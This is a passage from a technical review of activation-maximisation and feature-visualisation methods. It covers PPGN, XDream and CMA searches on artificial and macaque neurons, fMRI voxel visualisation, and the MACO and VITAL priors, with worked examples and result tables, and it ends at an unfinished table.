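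According to *Generalized Denoising Auto-Encoders as Generative Models* (2013), Vincent showed in 2011 that training certain denoising autoencoders amounts to fitting this gradient, and Alain and Bengio then generalised his result. Their proof does not depend on the network's design, but it assumes enough capacity, enough training examples and very little noise. With more noise, the output averages over a wider neighbourhood, so the gradient estimate gets cruder.

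A denoising autoencoder gives the gradient of log p(x) but not p(x) itself, which is another reason for PPGN to skip the accept-or-reject test. However, Alain and Bengio showed how to use a trained denoiser to estimate the difference in log probability between two inputs, and they used this estimate to run an approximate version of the test on artificial data.

### Four versions of PPGN

Nguyen and colleagues tried four ways of learning the prior. They compared the four by running long chains for "planetarium" and "kite" (the bird of prey), starting first from a real photograph or its code, then from random images or codes. They judged the images by eye and also assessed how well each chain mixed, meaning how quickly it moved on to different images.

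PPGN-x works on pixels. Its prior is a small convolutional denoising autoencoder trained on unlabelled ImageNet images with added noise of standard deviation 25.6. ε₁ absorbs σ², so the realism step is ε₁ · (r(x) − x). With ε₁ = 1, each step replaces the image with its denoised version, then adds the neuron's contribution and fresh noise. The images changed only slightly over hundreds of steps. They also grew blurry, probably because the denoiser averages over many possible originals.

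PPGN-h samples codes, which the paper labels "h", instead of images. It combines a DGN-AM generator with a separate denoising autoencoder for fc6 codes. The autoencoder is fully connected and compresses each code from 4,096 numbers to 500 before expanding it again. PPGN-h's chains mixed faster than those of PPGN-x, but its images were no better or more varied than DGN-AM's. Nguyen and colleagues thought the autoencoder had modelled the codes poorly.

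Joint PPGN-h makes the denoiser out of networks that already exist, by encoding the generator's image again:

r(y) = E(G(y)).

Because the generator tolerates disturbed codes, re-encoding can make an unrealistic code more realistic, so r(y) − y points in a useful direction. To make the pair of networks a proper denoising autoencoder, Nguyen and colleagues retrained the generator with noise on the pixels, the pool5 features and the codes. They kept the three losses that Dosovitskiy and Brox had used and added a fourth for errors in the code. This version mixed much faster than the previous ones and gave better images.

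Nguyen and colleagues removed some of these additions to find out which mattered. The version that gave the best images, Noiseless Joint PPGN-h, has no training noise and only the original three losses. It mixed slightly more slowly than the Joint version but still much faster than DGN-AM. They used it for all their main results, and "PPGN" without a suffix means this version from here on.

| Method | What changes at each step | Prior (ε₁) | Neuron (ε₂) | Noise (ε₃) |
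|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGN-AM, original form | Code | λ | 1 | 0 |
| DGN-AM, as rerun for comparison | Code | 0 | 1 | 10⁻¹⁷ |
| PPGN-x | Pixels | 1 | 10⁵ | 25.6 |
| PPGN-h | Code | 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 10⁻⁵ |
| Joint PPGN-h | Code | 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 1 on pixels, 4 on pool5, 1 on codes |
| Noiseless Joint PPGN-h | Code | 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 10⁻¹⁷ |

The best-performing version therefore needs no trained networks beyond those in DGN-AM. It uses the same kind of generator and adds a correction from re-encoding each image. Nguyen and colleagues say it is not formally a denoising autoencoder, so Alain and Bengio's theorem does not guarantee that the correction follows the gradient of log p(y). The practical evidence for this approach is that the generator tolerated noise of up to 20% of the average fc6 activation and the images improved.

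There is also some reason to doubt that the correction measures realism. An ideal denoiser for very small noise would leave the codes of typical photographs almost unchanged. But the reconstruction errors reported by Dosovitskiy and Brox imply that re-encoding changes even those codes noticeably, so part of the correction probably reflects the generator's limitations rather than a lack of realism. When the target neuron is in the encoder, as in most of these experiments, the realism term also depends on the same network that the images are supposed to help explain.

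### One update of one number

For one of the 4,096 numbers in a code, the update is

new y = y + ε₁ · (r(y) − y) + ε₂ · g + noise.

The program calculates r(y) by generating the image and encoding it again. It calculates g, the effect of y on the log probability of the category, by backpropagation through the target network and the generator.

Take some invented values, with ε₁ = 0.1 and ε₂ = 1 so that every term is visible. The number is currently 4, re-encoding gives 3, g is 0.25 and the noise happens to be 0.02. The new value is

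4 + 0.1 · (3 − 4) + 0.25 + 0.02 = 4.17.

The neuron's contribution outweighs the prior's, so the number rises. Some steps later, suppose that the number has reached 6, re-encoding gives 4.5 and the network has become almost certain of the category, so that g is only 0.01. With noise of −0.03, the new value is

6 + 0.1 · (4.5 − 6) + 0.01 − 0.03 = 5.83.

The prior now dominates and the number falls. The neuron's term fades because the derivative of the log probability approaches zero as the probability approaches one. A raw score has no such limit, so its gradient need not fade.

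### Where the variety comes from

This fading may explain how the learned prior produces variety. Once the network is nearly certain of the category, the prior can move the code elsewhere, and the neuron's term becomes strong again only if the probability drops. The real ε₁ is 10,000 times smaller than in the example, so the prior can outweigh the neuron's term only where the neuron's gradient is very weak.

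Nguyen and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they varied ε₁ for the "planetarium" neuron while keeping the noise fixed. With ε₁ at zero, the chain did not mix at all, the same problem DGN-AM had. With a small ε₁, it moved from one planetarium to another, and with a large ε₁, it moved between generic images that no longer showed a planetarium. The prior can therefore completely outweigh the neuron. Nguyen and colleagues set ε₁ to 10⁻⁵ because this value gave the best quality and variety for many categories.

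The noise seems to contribute almost nothing. Its standard deviation of 10⁻¹⁷ is tiny compared with an average fc6 activation of about 10, and the chain with ε₁ set to zero had the same noise but did not move. Larger amounts of noise often made the images worse without reliably speeding up the chain. Nguyen and colleagues say that they need some noise for the procedure to count as sampling, but with so little, there is no good reason to expect the chain to visit images in proportion to p(x|c). It is safer to use PPGN to find varied images than to measure how common each kind is.

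The generator's training may also have helped. Nguyen and colleagues note that an ordinary GAN can leave out whole kinds of image, because nothing forces it to have a code for every training photograph. Dosovitskiy and Brox's losses train the generator to reproduce each photograph from its code, so a search can find a wider range of images.

### How varied and realistic are the images?

For the "volcano" neuron, Nguyen and colleagues ran ten chains of 200 steps, which gave 2,000 images. They discarded those with a probability below 97% and displayed 400 of the rest. The volcanoes were dormant or erupting and had one peak or two, with forest, scree or glaciers below and skies from midday blue to black. The "pool table" images differed in the colour of the felt, the lighting, the camera angle and the room. They had also found several facets of this neuron with the mean-image method, including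 close-ups of balls on green felt and tables in dark rooms, but only by starting from averaged photographs of each facet.

Successive images in a chain resemble each other, so 2,000 images contain far fewer than 2,000 independent results. To show quality more fairly, Nguyen and colleagues also present the last image of one chain for each of 120 randomly chosen categories, without hand-picking any.

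They compared PPGN numerically with the auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN), a 2016 generator that takes a category as part of its input. AC-GAN had produced the highest-resolution ImageNet images until then, at 128 by 128 pixels.

| | Image size | Inception accuracy | Inception score | Similarity within a category | Categories that pass the variety test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 256 × 256 | 76.1% | 210.4 | 0.10 | 999 of 1,000 |
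| PPGN | 256 × 256 | 59.6% | 60.6 | 0.23 | 829 of 1,000 |
| PPGN, reduced in size | 128 × 128 | 54.8% | 47.7 | 0.25 | 770 of 1,000 |
| AC-GAN | 128 × 128 | 10.1% | not available | not available | 847 of 1,000 |

Inception accuracy is the share of images that Google's Inception classifier puts in the intended category. The Inception score is higher when that classifier is confident about each image and the images cover many categories. MS-SSIM measures how similar pairs of images are in structure at several scales, so a lower value means more variety. A category passes the variety test if its images are more varied than those of the least varied category in ImageNet.

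PPGN's images are much more recognisable than AC-GAN's by this measure. This is partly expected, because PPGN adjusts each image until one ImageNet classifier recognises it, and the measure is whether another ImageNet classifier does. Nguyen and colleagues describe the two methods' variety as similar, with 829 categories for PPGN and 847 for AC-GAN. At equal size, PPGN's figure is 770, which favours AC-GAN. PPGN is well short of real photographs on all four measures.

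The table has no row for DGN-AM, so the evidence that PPGN improved on its predecessor is a set of images that the researchers compared by eye. The difference is visible for "cardoon" and several other categories. Some of the side-by-side comparisons are less fair to DGN-AM because they use long chains, which cannot include the short runs and shrinking steps that produced DGN-AM's best images. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that DGN-AM's images look slightly worse in these comparisons than in the 2016 paper.

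### Many facets of a hidden neuron

A hidden neuron has no category, so there is no p(c|x) for it. Nguyen and colleagues instead use a softmax over all the channels at one position in the layer. The condition then requires the target neuron to be much more active than the other channels at that position. This makes the method usable, but the softmax can only loosely be interpreted as a probability because, unlike the output layer's values, the hidden layer's values were not trained to represent probabilities of real labels.

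PPGN generated images for unit 196 in AlexNet's fifth layer, which Yosinski and colleagues had identified as a face detector. The images included human faces from different angles, with and without hats, as well as masks and dog faces. Others were barely faces. One had something like green hair above a flesh-coloured patch, and several showed houses with windows that resembled eye sockets. For unit 243 in the same layer, a text detector, PPGN also produced a much wider variety of images than earlier methods had.

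The houses are the most informative of these images, because few people would have thought of testing a face detector on them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that unexpected facets like this can help to predict where a network will fail. The house images activated the neuron strongly relative to other channels, since the researchers again discarded anything below 97%. This doesn't establish that photographs of houses would do the same, but one could test that by showing the network some.

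Even with perfect sampling, the number of images of each kind would be a poor guide to the neuron's preferences. Suppose dog faces are nine times as common as masks under the prior, and the condition has a value of 0.5 for dog faces and 1 for masks. Multiplying the prior by the condition gives a ratio of 4.5 to 1, so about 82% of the images would show dogs although the neuron responds more to masks. ImageNet has many categories of dog and none for faces or people in general, so a prior learned from it could easily have such a bias. The neuron's activation for each image would be a better guide than the count.

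Both units are also special cases, because earlier researchers had already found a clear meaning for them. Gale and colleagues also asked people to judge PPGN images, and these viewers saw a common object for very few of the layer's channels.

### Scenes, missing patches and captions

As with DGN-AM, the generator could produce images for a network it had not been trained to match. Using an AlexNet trained on the Places collection, Nguyen and colleagues obtained realistic images for categories such as "alley" and "hotel room". PPGN's additional prior comes from networks trained on ImageNet, so it could have biased every scene towards ImageNet's usual subjects. The images suggest that it did not, at least at the small ε₁ Nguyen and colleagues used.

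They also used PPGN to fill in a missing patch of 100 by 100 pixels in a photograph. At each step, the program restored the known pixels, so only the patch could change. The patches usually had suitable content, such as the missing part of a bird, but often did not join up with their surroundings. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the fc6 code, which mostly describes the overall structure of an image and not its local detail. Penalising mismatches in the known pixels made the patches join up better.

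PPGN also generated images from captions, by sampling images for which a captioning network gave the chosen sentence a high probability. It produced recognisably different images for a red car and a blue car, and for oranges and a pile of oranges. Its images of tarmac and of a woman were reasonable, though neither is an ImageNet category. But the quality was lower than for single categories, and the method failed on some subjects outside the generator's training categories, such as giraffes.

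Some of the results were fooling images that scored highly for the caption. Nguyen and colleagues suggest three possible causes for the difficulties with captions: the gradients from the 10 to 15 words may conflict, the captioning network may be particularly easy to fool, or the gradient may degrade on its way back through such a deep combination of networks. Using shorter captions with the same networks would be a simple way to test the first cause, since there would be fewer words to conflict.

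## Searching the code without gradients, in artificial and biological neurons, from 2019

DGN-AM and PPGN both follow the target neuron's gradient, and calculating it requires every weight between the image and the neuron. A neuroscientist recording from a monkey's visual cortex doesn't know these weights, and measures only the number of spikes, or electrical pulses, that the neuron fires for each image.

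The code has 4,096 numbers, so estimating the gradient by changing one at a time and showing the neuron each new image would take more than 4,000 images for a single step of the search. *High-performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuron Control* (Wang and Ponce, 2022) gives the usual limit as 1,000 to 3,000 images for an experiment of 20 to 40 minutes. A practical search therefore has to change many numbers at once and keep the changes that raise the neuron's response.

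### Breeding codes with XDream

*Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) introduced XDream. This method combines Dosovitskiy and Brox's fc6 generator with a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates selective breeding. Connor and colleagues had already used genetic algorithms on monkey neurons, but they evolved shapes defined by a set of parameters, a much narrower range of images.

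Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*, describe the version that they tested on artificial networks:

1. The program starts with 20 random codes, and the generator turns each one into an image.
2. The program shows the images to the target neuron and records one score for each, such as an activation or a spike count.
3. It gives each code a weight that rises steeply with its score.
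4. To make a new code, it draws two parents at random in proportion to their weights, then takes half of the numbers from one parent and half from the other.
5. It mutates half of the new code's numbers by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.
6. Once it has 20 new codes, it returns to the generator and repeats the cycle. After 500 generations, the neuron has seen 10,000 images.

The weight of a code with score a is

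w = exp((a − a_min)/k), where k = (standard deviation of the scores)/2.

Suppose three codes score 10, 20 and 30. Their standard deviation is about 8.2, so k is about 4.1 and the weights are 1, 11.6 and 134. Each time the program draws a parent, it has a 91% chance of picking the best code and a less than 1% chance of picking the worst. Scores of 100, 200 and 300 would give the same percentages, because k grows with the spread of the scores. The program therefore needs no adjustment for neurons that fire faster than others.

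Combining two parents mattered little, as the search worked about as well when nearly all of a code's numbers came from one parent. The search failed without selection or mutation.

### Tests on artificial neurons

In an artificial network, researchers can run the search without using the weights and still check the result thoroughly. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, compared the neuron's response to each evolved image with its responses to all 1,431,167 images in their copy of ImageNet, far more than anyone could show to a monkey.

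They tested XDream on seven networks: CaffeNet, a network of the same design trained on the Places collection, two versions of ResNet with 152 and 269 layers, Inception-v3, Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2. In each network, they ran it on 100 neurons from each of four layers: an early, a middle, a late and the output layer. For CaffeNet's "goldfish" neuron, the highest activation was 30.67 among 10,000 random photographs and 40.55 across all of ImageNet. XDream reached 72.42 after showing the network 10,000 images.

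The evolved images produced significantly higher activations than the best ImageNet photographs in 26 of the 28 layers. The exceptions were the early layers of Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2, where XDream did not clearly beat even 10,000 random photographs. The method therefore works on networks quite unlike the generator's encoder, including very deep ones. This doesn't contradict the finding that DGN-AM's images became less clear for deeper networks, because Xiao and Kreiman measured activation and not clarity.

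Images that strongly activated a neuron were not always realistic. For the "loudspeaker" neuron, the photograph that activated it most showed a loudspeaker, while the evolved image had loudspeaker-like features but no realistic object. DGN-AM produced more realistic images with the same generator, so the generator alone does not keep a search among natural-looking images. One likely reason for the difference is that Nguyen and colleagues chose their settings by eye, whereas Xiao and Kreiman chose theirs to maximise activation.

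### How much does the generator matter?

Xiao and Kreiman also repeated the search with generators that invert each of CaffeNet's eight layers, and with no generator, searching the pixels directly. Searching over pixels worked poorly for most target layers. The exception was CaffeNet's second layer, where it did as well as the generators, presumably because those neurons respond to simple patterns that are easy to find.

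For deeper targets, the generators for layer 4 and above reached similar activations, although the output-layer generator did somewhat worse. Nguyen and colleagues got repeated fragments from convolutional codes, but if a layer 5 generator can activate neurons about as strongly as the fc6 generator, the neurons may not respond more strongly to whole objects than to fragments. The coherent layout of the fc6 images may then come largely from the generator. Xiao and Kreiman compared activations but not image layouts, so settling this would require measuring both in the same experiment.

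A generator trained on Places activated neurons about as strongly as one trained on ImageNet, both in CaffeNet and in the network trained to recognise scenes. Similar activations do not show that the two generators produced images of the same things.

### Did the search find the best image?

Ten searches from different random codes usually reached activations within about 10% of each other. The resulting images shared colours and shapes but differed in detail. Xiao and Kreiman then generated images from codes partway between the final codes of two searches. For neurons in fc6 and the output layer, the midpoint images produced lower activation than the images from either search, so the codes that strongly activate a neuron do not form one simple region.

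The search also appears to have needed more than 10,000 images in the deeper layers. When it began with codes for the 20 ImageNet photographs that most activated the neuron, it ended with higher activations than when it began with photographs that produced average or low activations. A better start would not have helped if the search had already been reaching the maximum. The choice of starting photographs made no significant difference in the second layer.

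Xiao and Kreiman tested the search against a known answer by replacing the neuron with a formula that scored each image by its closeness to a chosen picture. Using only this score, XDream produced a recognisable approximation of the picture within 10,000 images. The chosen pictures included computer-drawn objects and works of art, so the generator can approximate much more than ImageNet photographs. But this score improves smoothly as the image approaches the target, and a real neuron's response may guide the search much less effectively.

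### Noise

A biological neuron fires a different number of spikes each time it sees the same image. Xiao and Kreiman imitated this by drawing each response from a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. They set the scale so that a good photograph gave about 20 spikes on average, so a single response to it was typically off from that average by four or five.

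With this noise, XDream still beat 10,000 random photographs in four of the five layers tested, but not in CaffeNet's output layer, whose neurons are the most selective. Even when a good photograph gave only five spikes, XDream found images better than any in ImageNet for around half of the neurons in the other layers.

Noise also changed which search algorithm was best. Xiao and Kreiman tried two alternatives to the genetic algorithm that estimate a gradient from pairs of slightly different codes. Without noise, both did better than the genetic algorithm in the deeper layers and worse in the earlier ones. With noise, neither did better in any layer, and the simpler of the two often failed to find good images. A small change in the code probably alters the response by less than the noise does, so the estimated gradient points in a nearly random direction.

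### Neurons in the macaque visual cortex

Ponce and colleagues ran 46 experiments in the inferotemporal cortex of six macaques, on single neurons and on sites where the electrode picked up several neurons. They also tested the method in the primary visual cortex of a seventh animal. The search began with 40 grey textures. Each later generation kept the ten best codes unchanged and added 30 new ones. The monkey looked at a fixed point while each image appeared for a tenth of a second. The search ran for up to 250 generations and took one to three hours.

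A neuron's responses can drift over such a long session. To measure this, the researchers mixed the same reference images, including faces, body parts and places, into every session. Responses to the evolved images changed significantly in 45 of the 46 experiments, with average increases of 25 to 84 spikes per second, depending on the monkey. Responses to the reference images stayed about the same or fell slightly, so drift cannot explain the increases.

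In 24 of 46 experiments, the strongest evolved image drew a significantly stronger response than the strongest reference image. The reference image drew a significantly stronger response in one experiment, and the difference was not significant in the other 21. This is good evidence that the search works on real neurons, but the comparison is weaker than the one with ImageNet, because the reference images were hand-picked and the search had thousands of chances to find a strong response.

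For one neuron, called Ri-10, the search produced a brown shape on a plain background, topped by a smaller pink and brown area with several dark spots. Searches on different days produced similar images. The researchers also tested this neuron with 2,550 natural images, and five of the ten that activated it most showed a monkey's head and torso. The evolved image is consistent with a monkey, though someone who saw only that image might not have guessed it. Searches at other recording sites produced a black dot on tan, a small black square, or straight-edged shapes. Ponce and colleagues describe the images as far from naturalistic.

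According to a later study with the same generator, *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity and gaze behavior*, codes unlike those the generator was trained on can produce images that resemble no particular object. The search can therefore reach patterns that a generator of realistic objects might exclude, which may be an advantage when nobody knows what a neuron prefers.

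At one site, Ge-7, photographs of an animal carer in a mask and gown evoked slightly stronger responses than the evolved images, by about four spikes per second. Ponce and colleagues argue that the evolved image was still useful because it showed the features that mattered without the incidental contents of the photograph. But the generator can add incidental contents of its own, as with the lawn mower. In a more independent check, they used CaffeNet's fc6 features to compare the evolved images with new images, and found that this similarity helped predict how strongly the neurons responded to the new images.

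### A better search algorithm

The genetic algorithm had proved robust but was not the most efficient choice. In 2022, Wang and Ponce compared 12 algorithms on neurons from AlexNet and a version of ResNet-50, allowing each search only 3,000 images. The best was covariance matrix adaptation (CMA), which keeps one central code instead of a breeding population. In each generation, it samples codes around the centre and moves the centre towards a weighted average of the best ones. It also adjusts how widely it samples and, in principle, in which directions.

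They then compared CMA with the genetic algorithm on 70 AlexNet neurons, with five runs for each neuron at each noise level:

| Noise, as a share of the response | CMA's average activation relative to the genetic algorithm's |
|---|---|
| None | 196% |
| 20% | 152% |
| 50% | 146% |

Finally, they ran the genetic algorithm and a faster variant of CMA on the same sites in two monkeys. Of 14 experiments, they excluded two in which neither algorithm raised the firing rate. In the other 12, the final firing rate was on average 44% higher with CMA than with the genetic algorithm, close to the gain for artificial neurons with the most noise. The 2019 experiments had used the genetic algorithm, so their evolved images probably produced responses well below the neurons' maximum.

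With 4,096 numbers in the code, CMA's standard settings update the covariance matrix so slowly that it hardly changes, and the algorithm samples almost equally in all directions. Its success therefore did not come from adapting the matrix, the feature it is named after. Wang and Ponce attribute it to searching near the current centre and taking steps that turn the code less and less. The image depends mainly on the code's direction, and the codes grow longer during the search. A sideways step of length 1 turns a code of length 10 by almost 6 degrees, but a code of length 50 by only about 1 degree. The search therefore explores widely at first and makes finer changes later.

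To test this explanation, they built a version called SphereCMA, which uses the spherical geometry directly and shrinks the turns on a fixed schedule. Without noise, it beat CMA in all seven AlexNet layers, which supports the explanation. With the most noise, it had no clear advantage, so ordinary CMA remained a sensible choice for noisy recordings from real neurons.

A firing rate that has stopped rising does not prove the search has reached a peak, even with a better algorithm. In their 2026 experiments with BigGAN, Wang and Ponce tested this by changing the final code in small steps along different directions. At a peak, the response should fall on both sides. After searches that had raised the firing rate strongly, 52% of the directions that affected the response gave this bell-shaped curve, and 12% gave a steady slope. After weaker searches, 25% gave a bell-shaped curve and 36% a steady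 slope. A steady slope means a better image lies further along that direction, so the search's final image only partly shows what the neuron prefers.

### Fitting a model instead of using a generator

Researchers can also get around the missing gradient by recording responses to a fixed set of images, fitting an artificial network that predicts them, and running ordinary activation maximisation on that network. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo did this for neurons in macaque area V4 in 2019. Xiao and Kreiman point out that a fitted model provides gradients and can be queried any number of times, but its predictions may fail for images unlike those it was trained on. XDream avoids that risk because it tests every image on the neuron itself.

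Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, applied the fitted-model approach to human brain scans and argue that it removes the need for a generative model. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans of six people watching two hours of film clips. fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen in voxels, blocks of tissue that were about 3 millimetres across in this study and each contain many neurons. The researchers ran the clips through Inception V3, reduced the activations from 21 of its layers to about 78,000 numbers, and fitted a weighted sum of these numbers to each voxel's response.

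So the target is again a weighted set of neurons, but the brain data now determine the weights. Before the search, Shinkle and Lescroart subtracted the average weights of other voxels or regions, so that the image would emphasise what was distinctive about the target. They then followed the gradient for 2,500 steps from a plain grey or nearly black image. They used hand-designed priors instead of a generator. The search adjusted the strengths of the wave patterns that make up the image, rather than adjusting separate pixels, and slightly cropped and rotated the image at each step.

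Their first argument against the alternatives is that evolutionary search needs many repeated measurements. This argument is strong for brain scans, since one set of recordings can serve every voxel, while XDream needs a new session for each target. They also argue that methods based on GANs or diffusion models restrict researchers to a small range of networks. That seems less convincing for DGN-AM and XDream, because their generator is separate from the target and researchers could attach it to a fitted model of the brain.

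The images matched what neuroscientists already knew about many of the voxels. Images for the early visual area V2 had high-contrast patches in the expected part of the image, and images for face-selective areas had eyes and mouths. To test the predictions, Shinkle and Lescroart made images for five whole regions and showed them to people in the scanner. In each of the two people whose individual results they report, four of the five regions responded more to the images made for them than to those made for other regions. The difference was significant in three regions for one person, but in only one for the other.

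They also made images from the averaged models of four people and showed them to four others. The difference was significant in three of the five regions, including the face area and the body area. So for at least some brain regions, a generator is not needed to make images that activate them. But the images still depend on the features of Inception V3. If those features represent faces mainly through eyes and mouths, the images may emphasise these parts whether or not the brain does. Shinkle and Lescroart did not test images made with a generator for the same regions, so we cannot tell from their experiment which approach activates them more strongly.

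## Feature visualisation without a generative model, and tests with people, 2017 to 2025

Shinkle and Lescroart did not need a generator because other researchers had kept improving the hand-designed priors. Those researchers wanted images that were recognisable but came as much as possible from the target network. Their methods still use facts about real photographs, and the later methods use more such facts.

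### Searching over waves instead of pixels

Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad bands of light and dark to stripes a pixel or two wide. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. The Fourier transform F converts an image into these magnitudes and phases, and the inverse transform F⁻¹ converts them back. In photographs, broad waves are much stronger than fine ones.

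In *Feature Visualization*, the program adjusts a list z with one entry per wave, and the image is

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z),

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry and the weights w are larger for broader waves. Write X = w · z for one wave's coefficient in the image. In plain gradient ascent with step size ε, z changes by ε · w · ∂a/∂X, so the coefficient itself changes by

ε · w² · ∂a/∂X.

For the same gradient, a wave with ten times the weight therefore grows a hundred times faster. Olah and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that evens out the size of the steps, which reduces this advantage. They treated colour similarly. Red, green and blue tend to rise and fall together in photographs, so they measured this correlation in the training set and searched over new, uncorrelated colour variables.

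Changing the variables does not change which image has the highest activation, so a long enough search could still end in noise. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether their change of variables only sped up the search or also led to different results. They ran their searches for 2,560 steps, and the results kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially. So the images probably look natural partly because the search stopped early, as with DGN-AM.

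The other ingredient is a set of random transformations, which extends the older idea of jitter. Before each step, the program pads the image, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. The search becomes

z* = argmax E[a(τ(F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)))],

where τ is a random transformation and E is the average over all of them. Like jitter, this works against patterns that depend on an exact position. This matters because pooling, and filters that skip positions, leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient, which the search would otherwise copy into the image.

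Olah and colleagues made several images at once and rewarded differences between them, to show several facets of a neuron. They compared the images by which channels tended to be active together in each. For one GoogLeNet neuron, a single image seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Some of the varied images had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron responds mainly to the texture of fur. The training photographs were broadly consistent with this, and one that activated the neuron showed a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture. But rewarding differences can also add unrelated details, such as eyes, so misleading content can arise without a generator.

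### Fixing the strength of every wave

The 2017 method worked well on GoogLeNet but poorly on many later networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) examined the images it produced for a vision transformer (ViT), a network that divides an image into patches and compares them with one another. They averaged the wave strengths of ten images for each of the 1,000 output neurons. Fine waves were much stronger in these images than in ImageNet photographs, a difference they had not seen with older networks such as VGG.

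Their method, magnitude constrained optimisation (MACO), prevents this by fixing the magnitudes and searching only over the phases:

φ* = argmax E[a(τ(F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))))].

Here φ is the list of phases, and r is the list of magnitudes averaged over a set of natural images such as ImageNet. Fel and colleagues chose this split because experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly by phase. The split also halves the number of values to search. MACO needs only two transformations, random cropping (to about a quarter of the image on average) and a little added noise.

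Since the magnitudes determine an image's norm, MACO also keeps the norm fixed, as Erhan and colleagues had done in 2009. But fixing each wave's magnitude separately is a much tighter limit. Suppose an image consists of one broad and one fine wave, and a neuron's activation is twice the strength of the broad wave plus five times that of the fine one. If the two waves have average strengths of 10 and 1 in photographs, MACO's best image has an activation of 25. With only the norm fixed, the best image reaches about 54, and its fine wave is two and a half times as strong as its broad one. The MACO image would look more natural, but it would not show how much more strongly the neuron responds to fine detail.

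Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the 2017 method on 500 output neurons from each of three networks:

| | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from photographs of the category, MACO | 1,473 | 1,097 | 1,248 |
| The same, 2017 method | 1,815 | 1,817 | 1,837 |
| Fréchet inception distance, MACO | 230.7 | 241.7 | 312.7 |
| The same, 2017 method | 250.3 | 257.8 | 318.2 |
| Accuracy of six other classifiers on the images, MACO | 64–96% | 48–84% | 82–97% |
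| The same, 2017 method | 25–61% | 25–62% | 20–64% |

Lower values are better in the first four rows. The distance in the first two rows is calculated from features in the network's intermediate layers. MACO did better on every measure, most clearly in the test of whether other classifiers could identify the category. The gains in Fréchet inception distance were small, and both methods' images were still statistically far from photographs.

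MACO can also show which parts of an image mattered during the search. The program already calculates the gradient for every pixel, so it averages these gradients over all the steps and makes the regions with small values transparent. This is useful because an image with fixed magnitudes must contain every wave at full strength, even if the neuron responds only to a small object in one corner. DGN-AM calculates the same pixel gradients on the way back to the code, so researchers could make such a map for its images with little extra computation. The map might show, for example, that the gradients were small in the grass under a lawn mower.

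### Matching the features of chosen photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaced activation maximisation with a search for an image whose features have a similar distribution to those of about 50 reference photographs, selected for each neuron. For an output neuron, the program picks photographs of the neuron's category at random. For a hidden neuron, it picks the patches of photographs that activate the neuron most, with no more than one from each photograph.

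The program compares distributions by sorting. For each channel, it sorts the activations from every reference photograph by size and averages the sorted lists. It then matches the largest activation in the synthetic image with the largest in the averaged list, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. Take a channel with only three positions. If the synthetic image gives activations of 3, 9 and 1, and the averaged list is 2, 4 and 5, then the targets are 4, 5 and 2. The loss is the mean squared difference:

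[(3 − 4)² + (9 − 5)² + (1 − 2)²] / 3 = 6.

Most of this comes from the 9, which the search will push down towards 5, whereas activation maximisation might have pushed it higher. Lowering such high values discourages repetition, since a picture full of ostrich heads would produce too many high activations in the channels that respond to heads. The loss for a channel depends on how often each value occurs, not where, so it constrains layout only indirectly. Görgün and colleagues attribute some of their failures, such as an unrealistic Persian cat, to this lack of local detail.

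For hidden neurons, they multiply each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much it contributed to the target neuron's response. If grass activates many channels in photographs of birds but contributes nothing to a neuron for beaks, those activations should score close to zero, so the search should not add grass to the image. This addresses the lawn-mower problem directly if the scores are accurate.

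The main results for output neurons do not use these relevance scores, which is a serious gap. The loss includes neither the target neuron's activation nor the weights that distinguish it from other output neurons, so the neuron affects the result only through the choice of category for the reference photographs. If a network's "school bus" neuron responded to anything yellow, the program would still match the features of school bus photographs. When Görgün and colleagues did add the scores for output neurons, the image for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, showed only the cap and spore colour. They describe this as a trade-off between an image people can understand and one that is faithful to the network's reasoning.

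They tested the images in three ways, here for ResNet-50:

| | Classified correctly by ResNet-50 | Fréchet distance | Classified correctly by CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | 21.3% | 422.4 | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 360.7 | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 35.8 | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 58.8 | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | – | – | 69.1% |

DeepInversion is a 2020 method that raises a category's score while matching feature statistics. The last column uses CLIP, a separate network trained on images and their captions, so it is the fairest test of whether the images are recognisable. VITAL nearly matches real photographs on this test. The Fréchet distances here are computed from ResNet-50's own features, so they are not comparable with those in the MACO table, and they favour VITAL, which optimises something similar.

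The low figures for MACO are surprising because, in Fel and colleagues' own tests on a later version of ResNet, six classifiers that had played no part in making the images identified 82% to 97% of them. In Görgün and colleagues' rerun, the target network identified only 29.4%, and 2.1% when they made the images at a higher resolution. The two groups used different networks, image sizes and optimisers. Because the results vary so much with the settings, they are weak evidence about which method is better.

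The same caution applies to hidden neurons. Görgün and colleagues took 90 of them in ResNet-50 and compared the synthetic images with the 50 photographs that activated each neuron most. A synthetic image activated the neuron more than one of these photographs did about 56% of the time with VITAL, 31% with the 2017 method and 26% with MACO. VITAL's lead is odd because it is the only one of the three that does not maximise activation. In most of the layers XDream was tested on, its images produced higher activation than every ImageNet photograph, so MACO's low figure probably reflects the settings and not a limit of activation maximisation.

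### What each prior adds, hides and costs

All three methods use statistics of real photographs, so they differ from a generator in how much they use and of what kind.

| | Taken from photographs | Can wrongly add | Can hide | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
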